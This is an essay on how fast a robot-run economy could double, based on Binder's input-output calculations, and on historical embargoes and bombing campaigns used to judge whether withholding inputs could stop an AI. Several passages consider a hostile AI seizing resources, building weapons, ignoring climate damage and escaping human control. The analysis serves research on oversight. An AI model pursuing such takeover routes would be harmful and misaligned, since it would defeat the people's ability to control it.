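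Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has tried to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow in a series of posts. In the first, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), he finds that a fully automated American economy could double about once a year using today's production methods, whereas doubling now takes decades. He uses a method that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest steady growth that an economy's production methods allow when it reinvests everything it makes.

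### A two-industry example

A simple model economy makes only energy and machines. Producing one unit of energy a year takes three machines. Producing one machine a year takes half a machine and uses up 0.4 units of energy. For now, machines don't wear out and people consume none of the output.

If this economy makes 100 machines a year, it must also produce 40 units of energy. To expand both industries at a rate g, it has to add 3 × 40 × g = 120g machines a year to the energy industry and 0.5 × 100 × g = 50g to the machine industry. It has 100 new machines to divide between them, so 170g = 100 and g is 0.59 a year. The doubling time is 0.69/0.59, or about 1.2 years.

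Energy takes 120 of every 170 new machines, so savings there help most. The economy would double in 0.76 years if energy needed half as many machines, compared with 1.0 years if the machine industry itself needed half as many. Wear and delays in starting new machines both slow growth. If a tenth of all machines wore out each year, the economy would take 1.4 years to double. If nothing wore out but each new machine took six months to start work, it would take about 1.5 years.

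For hundreds of industries, economists write the same calculation as (I − A − D)x = gBx. Here x lists each industry's yearly output, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. For each unit of yearly output, A gives the goods used up, D the goods that replace worn-out equipment, and B the equipment and buildings required. The left side is what remains of each industry's output after subtracting those inputs and replacements, and the right side is what all the industries together need to grow at rate g. Solving the equation gives the growth rate and the mix of industries that achieves it. In the example, that mix is 40 units of energy for every 100 machines.

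### What do American data give?

Binder combined US government tables of what 398 industries bought from one another in 2017 with official figures on each industry's equipment and how fast it wears out. In his model, he then replaced all the workers with robots and computing. He assumed that a robot body costs $30,000 in mass production, that one server with eight AI chips can do the mental work of more than a hundred workers, and that technology otherwise stays the same.

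The table gives his doubling times for two ways of running the plants. Each row includes the costs and delays of the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Plants staffed day and night, with normal downtime | Plants that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 11 months | 7 months |
| Dearer minerals and fuel | 12 months | 7 months |
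| Time to build and install equipment | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output consumed, not reinvested | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two columns, so it would double in about 9 to 14 months, before subtracting consumption. He gets similar results for other rich countries.

The tables have a good record. Their inventor, the economist Wassily Leontief, used them in 1945 to predict how much steel America would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). But Leontief was predicting an economy that kept its workers and changed gradually. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17 per cent of output, compared with 1 per cent today. The equation also assumes that the hundredth identical factory produces as much as the first, and shortages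 of a particular part don't show up in dollar figures before they happen.

Robots make up only 1.4 per cent of output in this economy, and data centres 0.5 per cent. Even so, in Binder's figures, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. These figures assume plants staffed day and night, and don't yet allow for more expensive minerals or construction time. Binder writes in the later article that such a rise wouldn't affect growth significantly, but seven months is a big change, even though growth would still be very fast.

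The amount of computing each AI worker needs is especially uncertain. Binder relies on an estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, and the plausible range spans a factor of ten thousand. If the true figure were a hundred times his central estimate, a $425,000 server would replace about one worker instead of 130 and would take years to pay for itself. He expects the cost of running AI to keep falling, but the 2017 tables can't support that forecast about software and chips.

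Construction time slows growth less than one might expect. If buildings tied up materials for two years on average and equipment for six months, the doubling time would be 18 months, compared with 11 with no delay. Builders use materials gradually, so a two-year average wait corresponds to about four years of construction. Today's long lead times for turbines and transformers mostly reflect full order books rather than manufacturing time, so Binder leaves out the queues. That is reasonable for an economy that already has the right mix of factories, but getting to that mix takes years.

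A lack of customers wouldn't necessarily hold growth back either. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An AI building factories for its own purposes wouldn't need customers and could reinvest almost all of its output. If people took half the output, the economy would double every 20 months.

Today's production methods suit an economy that pays human wages, so an automated economy would probably change them. It could do without offices, driver's cabs and personnel departments. It might also go back to older methods. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with expensive machines, which raises output per worker but requires more equipment per tonne of steel. As a result, the von Neumann growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947. With cheap robot labour, a mill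 with many workers and little machinery could be the better choice again. Allowing for such changes, Binder thinks the economy could double in four to eight months, but this estimate depends on many more guesses than the first.

### How does Forethought estimate robot doubling times?

Forethought had already reached a similar figure in two simpler ways. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. If all of that value were new equipment, they would match their existing stock in about two years. Forethought then assumes that very capable AI managers could speed this up two- to fourfold, which gives a year or less. Counting the extra output from equipment added along the way, which Forethought leaves out, would reduce the initial two years to about 1.4.

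The other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would do so in five months. But making robots that fast would require new factories, which are expensive to build quickly, so Forethought lengthens the estimate to one or two years. It then shortens the estimate to about a year, because much of the present cost of a robot is human planning and design that AI could do.

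Even with the two methods, Forethought doesn't settle on one estimate. Its main text suggests that the number of robots might initially double in about a year, while its appendix ends with "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Binder's approach is more convincing because it includes the mines and power stations that supply a factory. On his assumptions, a $30,000 robot earns back its cost in six weeks. Its owner could then buy a second robot, but the economy couldn't double in six weeks because its supply of steel and electricity couldn't grow that quickly.

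Forethought also expects growth to speed up as manufacturers learn. Across the economy, production has to double about three times for costs to halve. If robots followed the same pattern, their growth rate would double after every three doublings. Starting from a one-year doubling time, nine doublings would take just over five years and multiply the number of robots by 512. But manufacturers usually had years to try out improvements between doublings, and it is unclear whether they would learn as much from a doubling that took only three months. Forethought also warns that some other kind of equipment might improve more slowly and slow the growth in robots.

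### How long would the first doubling take?

An economy can't grow at its von Neumann rate as soon as robots can do everything, because it starts with the wrong mix of industries. America has plenty of shops and houses but few factories that make machine tools. Binder modelled the shift in this mix across 71 industry groups, assuming a planner who maximises growth without cutting consumption below today's level.

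Machinery and metals double within months in this model because they start small. Electricity grows much more slowly because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment per unit of output. With half of output reinvested and a six-month construction delay, energy output takes 4.3 years to double for the first time and another 2.3 years to double again. Across the assumptions Binder finds most plausible, the first doubling takes roughly 4 to 5 years. With only 30 per cent reinvested and a one-year delay, it takes 6.7 years.

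Even these figures assume that every plant runs day and night from the start. At today's working hours, the first doubling would take 4.3 years with no construction delay. The model's robot population passes 20 million after about four years, roughly as in Denain and Rivière's faster scenarios.

Converting existing buildings and machines to new uses would save a few months at most. Much of America's $50 trillion of equipment and buildings is housing, which is little use for making turbines, and most of the rest is already in use. An AI that didn't care about living standards could take more of what people now consume and might expand industry faster than Binder's planner. But people would notice the shortages and try to stop it, so it would first need enough control to overcome their resistance.

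These years begin only when machines can do all the necessary work, and the new power stations and factories built during them would be hard to hide. But early growth would be uneven, so an AI that needed mainly machinery and metal, for instance to make weapons, could have much more of both long before the electricity supply doubled.

### Would metals or oil run out?

Miners generally dig the best ore first, and have to crush more rock for each tonne of metal as the ore gets poorer. The copper content of ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent now. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's wiring and equipment would mean mining about as much copper as has been mined in all of history. Binder estimates that the equipment needed per tonne of copper would rise by about a third in an economy twice the present size, double in one five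 times as large, and more than triple in one ten times as large.

Needing more mining equipment would barely affect growth, because mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output. Binder finds that, with plants staffed day and night, realistic increases in the equipment needed to mine copper, iron and other metals would lower the growth rate from 0.79 a year to about 0.77. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed twenty times as much equipment, the rate would fall only to 0.75.

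Copper ore might suddenly get much worse at some point. Below about 0.1 per cent copper, most of the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary minerals instead of forming grains that machines can separate, and extracting them may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy that doubled every year would grow tenfold in a little over three years, and by then it would be getting close to that limit. Manufacturers could switch to aluminium for most wiring, since an aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one that carries the same current but weighs half as much. Dysprosium, a rare earth that helps magnets work at high temperatures, is harder to replace, and miners would have to extract 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths to get enough of it. Shortages like these would raise costs and force redesigns in a rapidly growing AI economy, but they probably wouldn't stop growth in the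 first few doublings.

Oil is a more serious problem because people burn it. They have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy twice the present size would take 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels. Building enough for an economy five times the present size would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, which is more than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal for much longer. Companies can make liquid fuel from coal or gas, although few plants do so now.

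If oil and gas wells needed five times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 a year. A grid run on solar panels and batteries, at the costs expected in 2030, would reduce it to 0.45, and a nuclear grid to 0.50. The solar and nuclear rates imply doubling times of about 18 and 17 months, even with no construction delays. Binder's range of 9 to 14 months therefore fits an economy that still burns a lot of fossil fuel. In his later article, he says an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

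People would have strong reasons to accept the slower growth, since burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate. A hostile AI might not be deterred by climate damage, and if it controlled enough coal, it could avoid the delay, at least until heat and storms began to damage its own equipment.

### Why would solar power slow growth?

Energy payback time is the time an energy system takes to produce the energy needed to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all the panels' output went into making more panels, their number could grow by at most a tenth a day, so it would take about seven days to double. An economy that ran entirely on these panels couldn't keep growing faster than that.

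Binder calculates that, with today's methods, the payback time is about 30 days for American electricity generation and would be about 1.6 years if solar farms replaced the existing power stations. A gas-fired station needs far less equipment than a solar farm to produce the same electricity, because its fuel already contains the energy. Switching the whole economy to solar power would reduce its maximum growth rate from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, lengthening the doubling time from about 7 months to 17. These rates leave out construction delays and the offices and other facilities that only human workers need.

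Binder thinks engineers could remove most of this limit by designing panels to be quick to make instead of long-lasting. A normal panel lasts about 25 years, which makes sense when demand grows slowly. But in an economy that doubles every year, a panel's output in its twentieth year would be a negligible part of the supply.

Binder proposes a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. The film would hold two very thin layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light well, and would need to last only one year. Batteries that store energy by turning rust into iron would provide power at night. With a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the whole system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. After adding the factories and construction delays, Binder calculates that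 the system could double in 16 days at best.

Some of this rests on measurements. Engineers know how much energy it takes to make a kilogram of steel, aluminium or plastic, and laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have converted 28 per cent of sunlight into electricity. But the complete system is only a design, which Binder developed with help from AI models. Nobody has shown that such a thin film could survive a year outdoors at the efficiency he assumes. One of the battery's catalysts would also have to last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. The design is good evidence that physics allows an energy system to copy itself in weeks, but weak evidence that engineers could build one soon.

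Even if energy were completely free, machine tools and steel would limit the growth rate with today's other methods to about 1.5 a year, up from 1.15. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips might limit growth even with better technology, since they have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from first principles.

A 16-day doubling time couldn't last long in any case. At the output he assumes, covering all the land on Earth with these panels would provide about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 330 times the 18 terawatts in his smallest case. Growing from 18 to 6,000 terawatts would take fewer than nine doublings, or under five months. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which the perovskite contains, would run out much sooner, at around 100 terawatts.

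Short-lived panels would also make an AI more dependent on its factories. Ordinary solar panels could keep a data centre running for decades after an embargo began, but short-lived ones would leave it without power in about a year.

### Could chip production keep up?

Some readers of Binder's series think that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year would be the hardest part. His tables can't rule this out, because they treat a dollar's worth of chips the same whichever factory made them. If only TSMC can make a particular processor, extra capacity at an older plant doesn't increase its supply.

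Binder doubts that chips would be a bottleneck but says he hasn't studied the question in detail. His main argument is that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could afford to build far more chip plants and to start them early. That works if money limits chip production, but the current shortage of chips and memory suggests money isn't the only limit.

But a slow chip industry might not slow everything else equally. If the world's stock of computing grew by only 30 per cent a year, but better software halved the computing each AI worker needed every year, the number of AI workers could still grow 2.6-fold a year. The chips that control robots' motors are also simpler, and many more factories can make them. A shortage of advanced chips could therefore easily delay the first few doublings, but it could hold growth back for decades only if software also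 stopped becoming more efficient.

### What if some tasks still need people?

Many economists expect much slower growth than Binder does, mainly because they doubt that machines will soon do everything. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to "weak links", essential tasks that act as bottlenecks for the whole economy. In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a model with such bottlenecks to argue that they might restrain growth even with widespread automation, although growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

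How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When the elasticity is zero, more of one task can't make up for any shortfall in another, just as extra left shoes can't make up for missing right ones. When it is 0.5, total output is Y = 1/(w₁/Y₁ + w₂/Y₂ + …), where Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the outputs of individual tasks relative to today, and their weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to one.

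Suppose tasks with a total weight of 10 per cent stay at today's level. If machines do ten times as much of everything else, total output rises to 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3 times today's level. If they do a hundred times as much, it rises to about 9.2 times. However much they do, total output cannot exceed ten times today's level.

That ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. With the same 10 per cent fixed, it changes as follows.

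| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible output, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no growth) |
| 0.25 | about 2 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 billion |

If the elasticity is one or more, there is no ceiling. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. The formula needs the elasticity between tasks, which is not quite the same, because companies can replace workers by automating more tasks as well as by doing more of the already automated ones. Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks in an economy a hundred times the size of today's.

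Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of the productivity growth that followed. Machines kept improving faster than people did, but that helped only as companies used them for more tasks. In the economists' simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

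Those dates deserve some caution. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated, a method they describe as a "heroic measurement". In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that even their fastest scenario has growth of only 13 per cent a year in 2040, whereas he expects at least 30 per cent because he thinks automation will come sooner.

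Binder and the economists disagree less than it may seem about how easily one input can replace another. His main calculation uses fixed recipes, which allow no substitution and are therefore stricter than an elasticity of 0.5. His economy grows quickly because the supply of every input can grow. Trammell and Korinek also conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even without automating research. Binder argues that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen. He also points out that heavy industry doesn't need hairdressers or lawyers, so many of the jobs that seem hardest to automate wouldn't hold it back.

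He also has an answer for partial automation. If people still had to do one task in twenty, those whose jobs had disappeared could move into the remaining ones, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This is a strong reply to the tenfold ceiling, which assumes that nobody changes jobs. Retraining an accountant as an electrician would take time, though an AI coach might help, and the argument assumes that people are willing to switch.

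Automating a weak link also becomes more valuable as fewer remain, a point made in Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). At an elasticity of 0.5, reducing the fixed share from 100 per cent to 99 per cent raises the ceiling on output by only 1 per cent, while reducing it from 2 per cent to 1 per cent doubles it. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which machines learn tasks from data. In the model, investment flows towards the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading. But a large reward doesn't guarantee quick success, as the long wait for self-driving cars suggests.

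In an introduction to a repost of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Vasco Grilo comments that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables are good evidence that equipment could multiply quickly if machines did all the work, but they contain no information about when machines will be able to do it.

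The last unautomated tasks would be a weakness for an AI that wanted to escape human control, even if they hardly slowed growth, because the rest of industry would depend on the people who did them, who might be few. Weak links like these are dangerous for people too. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that they may delay the benefits of AI while bringing some of the risks forward, because breaking one link can do a lot of damage. Software, for example, makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between software and other inputs is 0.5, an infinite supply of software would raise output by only 2 per cent, but losing 99 per cent of it would cut output by about two-thirds.

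## What happens to production when an essential input is deliberately cut off?

Jones's figure for the loss of software comes from a formula, and nobody has tested it by experiment. But governments have often tried to cut their enemies off from fuel, metals and machine parts, expecting industry to stop. The leverage claim, that people could stop an AI by withholding what it needs, depends on how often such attempts work. In the best-documented cases, the victim's industry mostly kept going with some losses, but Germany's loss of fuel in 1944 was an important exception.

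### Why did bombing stop Germany's fuel but not its ball bearings?

Ball bearings let the moving parts of engines and other machines turn with little friction. In 1943 about half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. American air commanders believed the best way to damage an enemy's economy was to disable a few industries like this one. On 17 August they sent 200 bombers to Schweinfurt, and by September its output had fallen to 35 per cent of its earlier level.

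Allied planners were right that German industry couldn't do without bearings. But the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1987), a reprint of a 1945 summary report based on inspections of German factories and records, found no evidence that the attacks on bearing plants measurably affected essential war production. German manufacturers had large stocks of bearings, and engineers redesigned equipment to use other types. The bombs damaged the buildings much more than the machine tools inside them. An official with unlimited power to requisition men and materials moved production to scattered sites, and output was back to normal by the autumn of 1944, despite further raids.

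The Germans also had time to recover. The Americans lost 36 of their 200 bombers in the first raid. On 14 October they sent 228, and German defences destroyed 62 and damaged another 138. The Americans could not keep losing planes at that rate, so they left Schweinfurt alone for four months. It is therefore hard to tell whether bearings were a poor target or the attackers stopped too soon.

Aircraft factories recovered too. In early 1944 bombers hit every known aircraft plant in Germany, but the German air force still accepted 39,807 planes that year, compared with 15,596 in 1942. The industry had started with a lot of unused capacity. Much of German industry worked only one shift a day throughout the war, so managers could often replace a damaged machine with an idle one. Chip plants already run day and night, so they don't have this spare capacity.

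Germany had little crude oil of its own and relied on synthetic fuel plants. These plants made all its aviation petrol, with nearly all of it coming from thirteen of them. The Allies began bombing the plants in May 1944, and output of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September.

The German government put as many as 350,000 people to work on repairs, new sites and underground plants. At Leuna, the largest plant, several thousand workers restored some production within about ten days of the first attack. The bombers returned on 28 May. Over the following year the Allies attacked Leuna 22 times and dropped about one and a half times as many bombs on it as on the ball-bearing industry. The plant averaged 9 per cent of its capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. Its huge, interconnected equipment was much harder to split up and move than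 machine tools, and by 1944 the bombers had long-range fighters to protect them, so the Allies could keep attacking.

Germany's fuel stocks lasted about six months. The air force cut back pilot training, and in December 1944 the army began an offensive without enough fuel to finish it, hoping to capture some from the Allies. Early in 1945 the Germans gathered 1,200 tanks at the Vistula to stop the Soviet army, but the tanks ran out of petrol and were overrun. The Soviet capture of Romania's oilfields in August 1944 had contributed to the shortage, but the monthly records leave little doubt that the bombing of the synthetic fuel plants caused most of the loss of aviation fuel.

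The American economist Mancur Olson attributed Germany's resilience to substitution. According to a VoxEU column by the economic historian Mark Harrison, Olson thought that an economy under attack would protect its essential uses of a scarce good by giving up less important ones. He criticised planners who relied on models with fixed proportions of inputs, such as Leontief's input-output tables. Such models always predict that losing an essential input will be crippling, because they assume that producers never change their mix of inputs. Binder's growth estimates use the same tables, so they would be a poor guide to how an automated economy would cope with an embargo.

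Olson's explanation fits the bearings well and helps to explain why the attacks on fuel took months to do their full damage. The synthetic fuel plants also made most of Germany's nitrogen, which went into both fertiliser and explosives. When the supply shrank, officials kept the explosives factories going by taking nitrogen from farmers. This substitution postponed the shortage, but by the end of 1944 there was little left to take, and workers were filling out shells with rock salt.

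Harrison and Voth conclude that Germany's economy eventually cracked, but only after the Allies had spent far more time and effort than they expected. Germany also tried to break Britain's economy but gave up too early to succeed.

### What happened when Russia stopped selling gas to Germany?

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it supplied about 55 per cent of Germany's natural gas. The gas came by pipeline, and Germany had no terminal where ships could deliver liquefied gas instead. On 7 March Rüdiger Bachmann and eight other economists published a forecast that a sudden stop in supply would reduce Germany's output by between 1 and 3 per cent in the first year, a loss comparable to an ordinary recession.

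Many people thought this was far too optimistic. Studies paid for by trade unions and business groups predicted losses of 6 to 12 per cent. The head of BASF, a chemical company that used a lot of Russian gas, warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't really work. The main fear was a cascade in which a gas shortage would mean less glass, then fewer bottles, then less medicine, until the whole economy had shrunk along with the gas supply.

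Germany decided to keep buying Russian gas, but Russia cut off the supply. Flows through the main pipeline fell to 40 per cent of normal in June 2022, then to about 20 per cent, and stopped on 31 August. A year later, *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) compared the forecasts with what had happened. German output grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022 as a whole, although it shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated.

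Moll and Schularick helped write the original forecast, so they were assessing their own work. They also accept that growth figures can't directly confirm a forecast about what output would have been otherwise. But the 12 per cent forecast could be right only if the German economy would have grown by about 12 per cent with the gas still flowing, which is implausible.

From July 2022 to March 2023, the lost Russian gas amounted to 41 per cent of Germany's usual consumption. Extra imports made up 33 percentage points, with Norway the largest source, and gas users cut their consumption by 20 per cent. Together these more than covered the loss, and the surplus went into storage. Industry used 26 per cent less gas, yet total industrial production hardly fell. Output in energy-intensive industries fell by almost 20 per cent, but their customers could buy the same goods abroad. BASF cut ammonia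 production, which uses a lot of gas, at its main German site and brought in ammonia from elsewhere, including its own plants in America.

Moll and colleagues use a simple formula to explain why the forecasts differed so much. Gas accounts for about 1 per cent of German spending. If nothing could replace it, losing 20 per cent of the gas would reduce output by 20 per cent. But if other inputs can replace it very slightly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.05, output as a share of normal is (0.01g⁻¹⁹ + 0.99)^(−1/19), where g is the share of gas that remains. The same shortage then reduces output by only 2.7 per cent.

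The formula is much less reassuring when the shortage is larger, though people often take comfort from the result above. The first row below is from Moll and colleagues, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Gas lost | Output lost if nothing can replace gas | Output lost at an elasticity of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% |

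At this elasticity, Germany's output would have fallen by about a quarter if it had lost 41 per cent of its gas and imported no extra. The true loss would probably have been smaller, since substitution gets easier with time. A glassmaker can't switch a furnace from gas to oil overnight, but may be able to in a few months. Even so, Germany coped largely because other countries sold it gas, and only partly because its factories adjusted.

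Government policy helped too. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that the original forecast was right, but argues that it depended on people still having a reason to save gas. Suppose a household normally uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and the price per kilowatt-hour rises from 5 cents to 25, raising its bill from €500 to €2,500. A price cap of 12 cents would reduce the bill to €1,200, but the household would save only 12 cents for each kilowatt-hour it didn't use. Germany instead gave households a fixed payment based on past consumption. In this example the payment is €1,040, which leaves a bill of €1,460, and the household still saves the full 25 cents for each kilowatt-hour it avoids by turning down the heating.

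Moll and colleagues calculate that milder temperatures explain less than 13 per cent of the gas saved in 2022, though some people credit the mild winter for the outcome. Europe also had bad luck that year, when French nuclear reactors and Europe's dams produced unusually little electricity and a fire shut a large American gas export plant for months. Sceptics point out that Germany went on filling its stores with Russian gas until August. The stores were still about 65 per cent full when winter ended, and Moll and colleagues estimate that they would have been 25 per cent full if Russian gas had stopped in April.

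The April estimate assumes that Germany could still have bought as much gas from other suppliers. That is less certain, because Europe got its extra liquefied gas by paying very high prices for cargoes that had been going to other countries. Germany's adjustment therefore depended on its wealth and left less gas for others.

Moll and colleagues think their findings hold lessons for a conflict between China and Taiwan, because market economies adapt better than people expect. This seems too optimistic for chips. Many countries sell gas, and Norwegian gas heats a furnace as well as Russian gas, but every leading AI chip comes from TSMC.

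### Did rare earths give China more power in 2025 than in 2010?

In 2010 China produced about 97 per cent of the world's rare earths, which are used in robots' magnets. That year it cut sales to Japan during a naval standoff. Levi recalls in *Does China Have a Rare Earth Weapon?* that panic spread as governments and markets wondered whether China had found a powerful new weapon.

In *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2014), Eugene Gholz found that markets quickly corrected the problem caused by China's limits on rare earth exports, without much help from governments, and that China's advantage was "fleeting". This should have been close to the best possible case for economic coercion, because China supplied almost all rare earths and buyers treated them as vital. But high prices encouraged companies to open mines outside China and manufacturers to use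 less, while smugglers got round the export limits.

China tried again in April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States. It required exporters to get a licence for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, and the magnets made from them. In October it announced much wider rules. According to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*, even a foreign company shipping goods between two other countries would have needed Chinese permission if the goods contained more than 0.1 per cent of the controlled Chinese materials.

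President Trump responded by threatening a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, 2025). Within weeks the two governments made a deal. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States postponed a rule extending its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies (Clark Hill, *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls*, 2025). The United States also agreed to lower its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent. China may have wanted these concessions more than it wanted to stop anyone's production.

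By then, China's share of rare-earth production had fallen from its 2010 level to about 69 per cent, but it still had 85 per cent of the world's processing capacity, according to Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar*. A new mine in Australia is little help if the ore has to go to China for refining, so China's share of production understated its power. The October rules also restricted the technology for refining rare earths and making magnets, including know-how for setting up and repairing production lines. China was therefore trying to hold back the new suppliers that had weakened its position after 2010.

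Since then the two governments have kept extending the truce for short periods. The suspension of the October rules was due to end on 10 November 2026, but the day before, China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. Later in November China also extended the suspension of a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, to 27 January, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Sellers of these metals still need licences and can't supply American military users. The licensing rules of April 2025 stayed in force when China suspended the October ones.

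A threat that comes up for renewal every two months may be more useful to China than an embargo. It keeps buyers worried without cutting off their supply, and investors may hesitate to build a refinery that a lasting truce would make unprofitable. But it also gives buyers time to stockpile. New supply takes longer to develop. China produced 99 per cent of the world's gallium in 2024, and according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*, nobody expected the replacement plants to reach a useful scale within a year of the November 2025 truce.

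### Does the closure of the Strait of Hormuz add a stronger case?

The largest cut-off began in 2026, when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, after American and Israeli forces attacked the country on 28 February. The closure disrupted about 18.4 million barrels of oil a day, roughly a fifth of the world's supply, according to Down To Earth's *Hormuz disruption hits 18.4 million barrels daily oil flow* (2026). It also stopped a large part of the trade in liquefied gas and fertiliser ingredients. The head of the International Energy Agency called it the biggest energy crisis ever.

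The consultancy McKinsey, cited in Business Today's *Hormuz crisis exposed the world's energy weak spots*, estimates that people made up for about 45 per cent of the lost oil, or 6.8 million barrels a day, by using less. Other routes, stocks and changes in trade covered the rest. Wealthy countries released a record 400 million barrels from their reserves. McKinsey's figures imply a total loss of about 15 million barrels a day, so the release would have covered the full loss for less than four weeks.

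The effects varied widely between countries. By May, drivers and businesses in Sri Lanka, Pakistan, Bangladesh, India and the Philippines were short of fuel, and some governments had imposed shorter working weeks. India and China could burn more of their own coal. Richer countries mostly paid higher prices, although some petrol stations in France had run out of fuel by September.

In May the consultancy Wood Mackenzie warned that if the Strait of Hormuz stayed largely closed all year, oil could approach $200 a barrel and the world economy could shrink by 0.4 per cent (Schuler, 2026, *Hormuz Closure Could Send Oil to $200 and Trigger Global Recession*). Oil was near $104 in mid-September, when only four ships crossed the strait in a day (Bottomley, 2026, *'Effectively Closed'*), and about $113 by the end of October. These lower prices don't prove the warning wrong, because a ceasefire and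 a June agreement revived some traffic before fighting resumed in July.

Saudi Arabia had also prepared for a closure, with a pipeline that could carry 7 million barrels a day to the Red Sea instead. But an attacker could strike the replacement too, as at Leuna. In September, drones launched from Iraq shut the pipeline down, and by the end of that month it was running at about half its capacity, according to Strategic Energy Map's *Energy infrastructure news* (2026), an online log of the crisis.

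The closure is a larger shock than the others and shows that a country can block a vital supply without producing much of it. Iran only had to make the journey too dangerous for tankers. But the closure is a worse guide to what would happen if everyone refused to supply a single buyer, because it hurt dozens of countries, all of which had reasons to share oil, open new routes and press for a settlement.

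### What decides whether a cut-off works?

Stocks determine how long the victim has. If it holds enough for s months of normal use and a share p of its supply continues, the stock lasts s/(1−p) months. A three-month stock lasts three months if the supply stops completely, but fifteen months if 80 per cent keeps arriving. An embargo that stops most deliveries can still fail, because the rest make the stock last longer. The effect also depends on how quickly the input is used up. A tank burns its fuel in a day, but its bearings last for years. An embargo on magnets would stop an AI's owners from building new robots long before it stopped the old ones, whereas a data centre without electricity stops as soon as its batteries and generator fuel run out.

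Good substitutes can make stocks less important, but how much they help depends on how much of the supply is missing. German households could turn down their heating by a few degrees, but they couldn't have heated their homes with a tenth of their usual gas.

A supplier's power to disrupt production depends on how much it controls of the stage with the fewest alternative suppliers, and on whether the buyer can get the rest elsewhere. Its overall market share is a weaker guide. China had 97 per cent of rare-earth production in 2010 and 69 per cent in 2025, but it had more power in 2025 because it had learnt to control more of the later stages and the technology. Russia supplied more than half of Germany's gas, but Germany could turn to other sellers that were friendly and had some gas to spare.

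New supply has to arrive before stocks run out, and in these cases the wait ranges from days to years. Leuna's workers needed about ten days to restore some production. Germany opened its first terminal for liquefied gas in December 2022, some ten months after the invasion. Qatar expects repairs to its missile-damaged gas export plants to take three to five years. An attacker who destroys equipment can impose a much longer wait than a seller who only refuses to sell, because the seller's plants still exist and the seller may change its mind.

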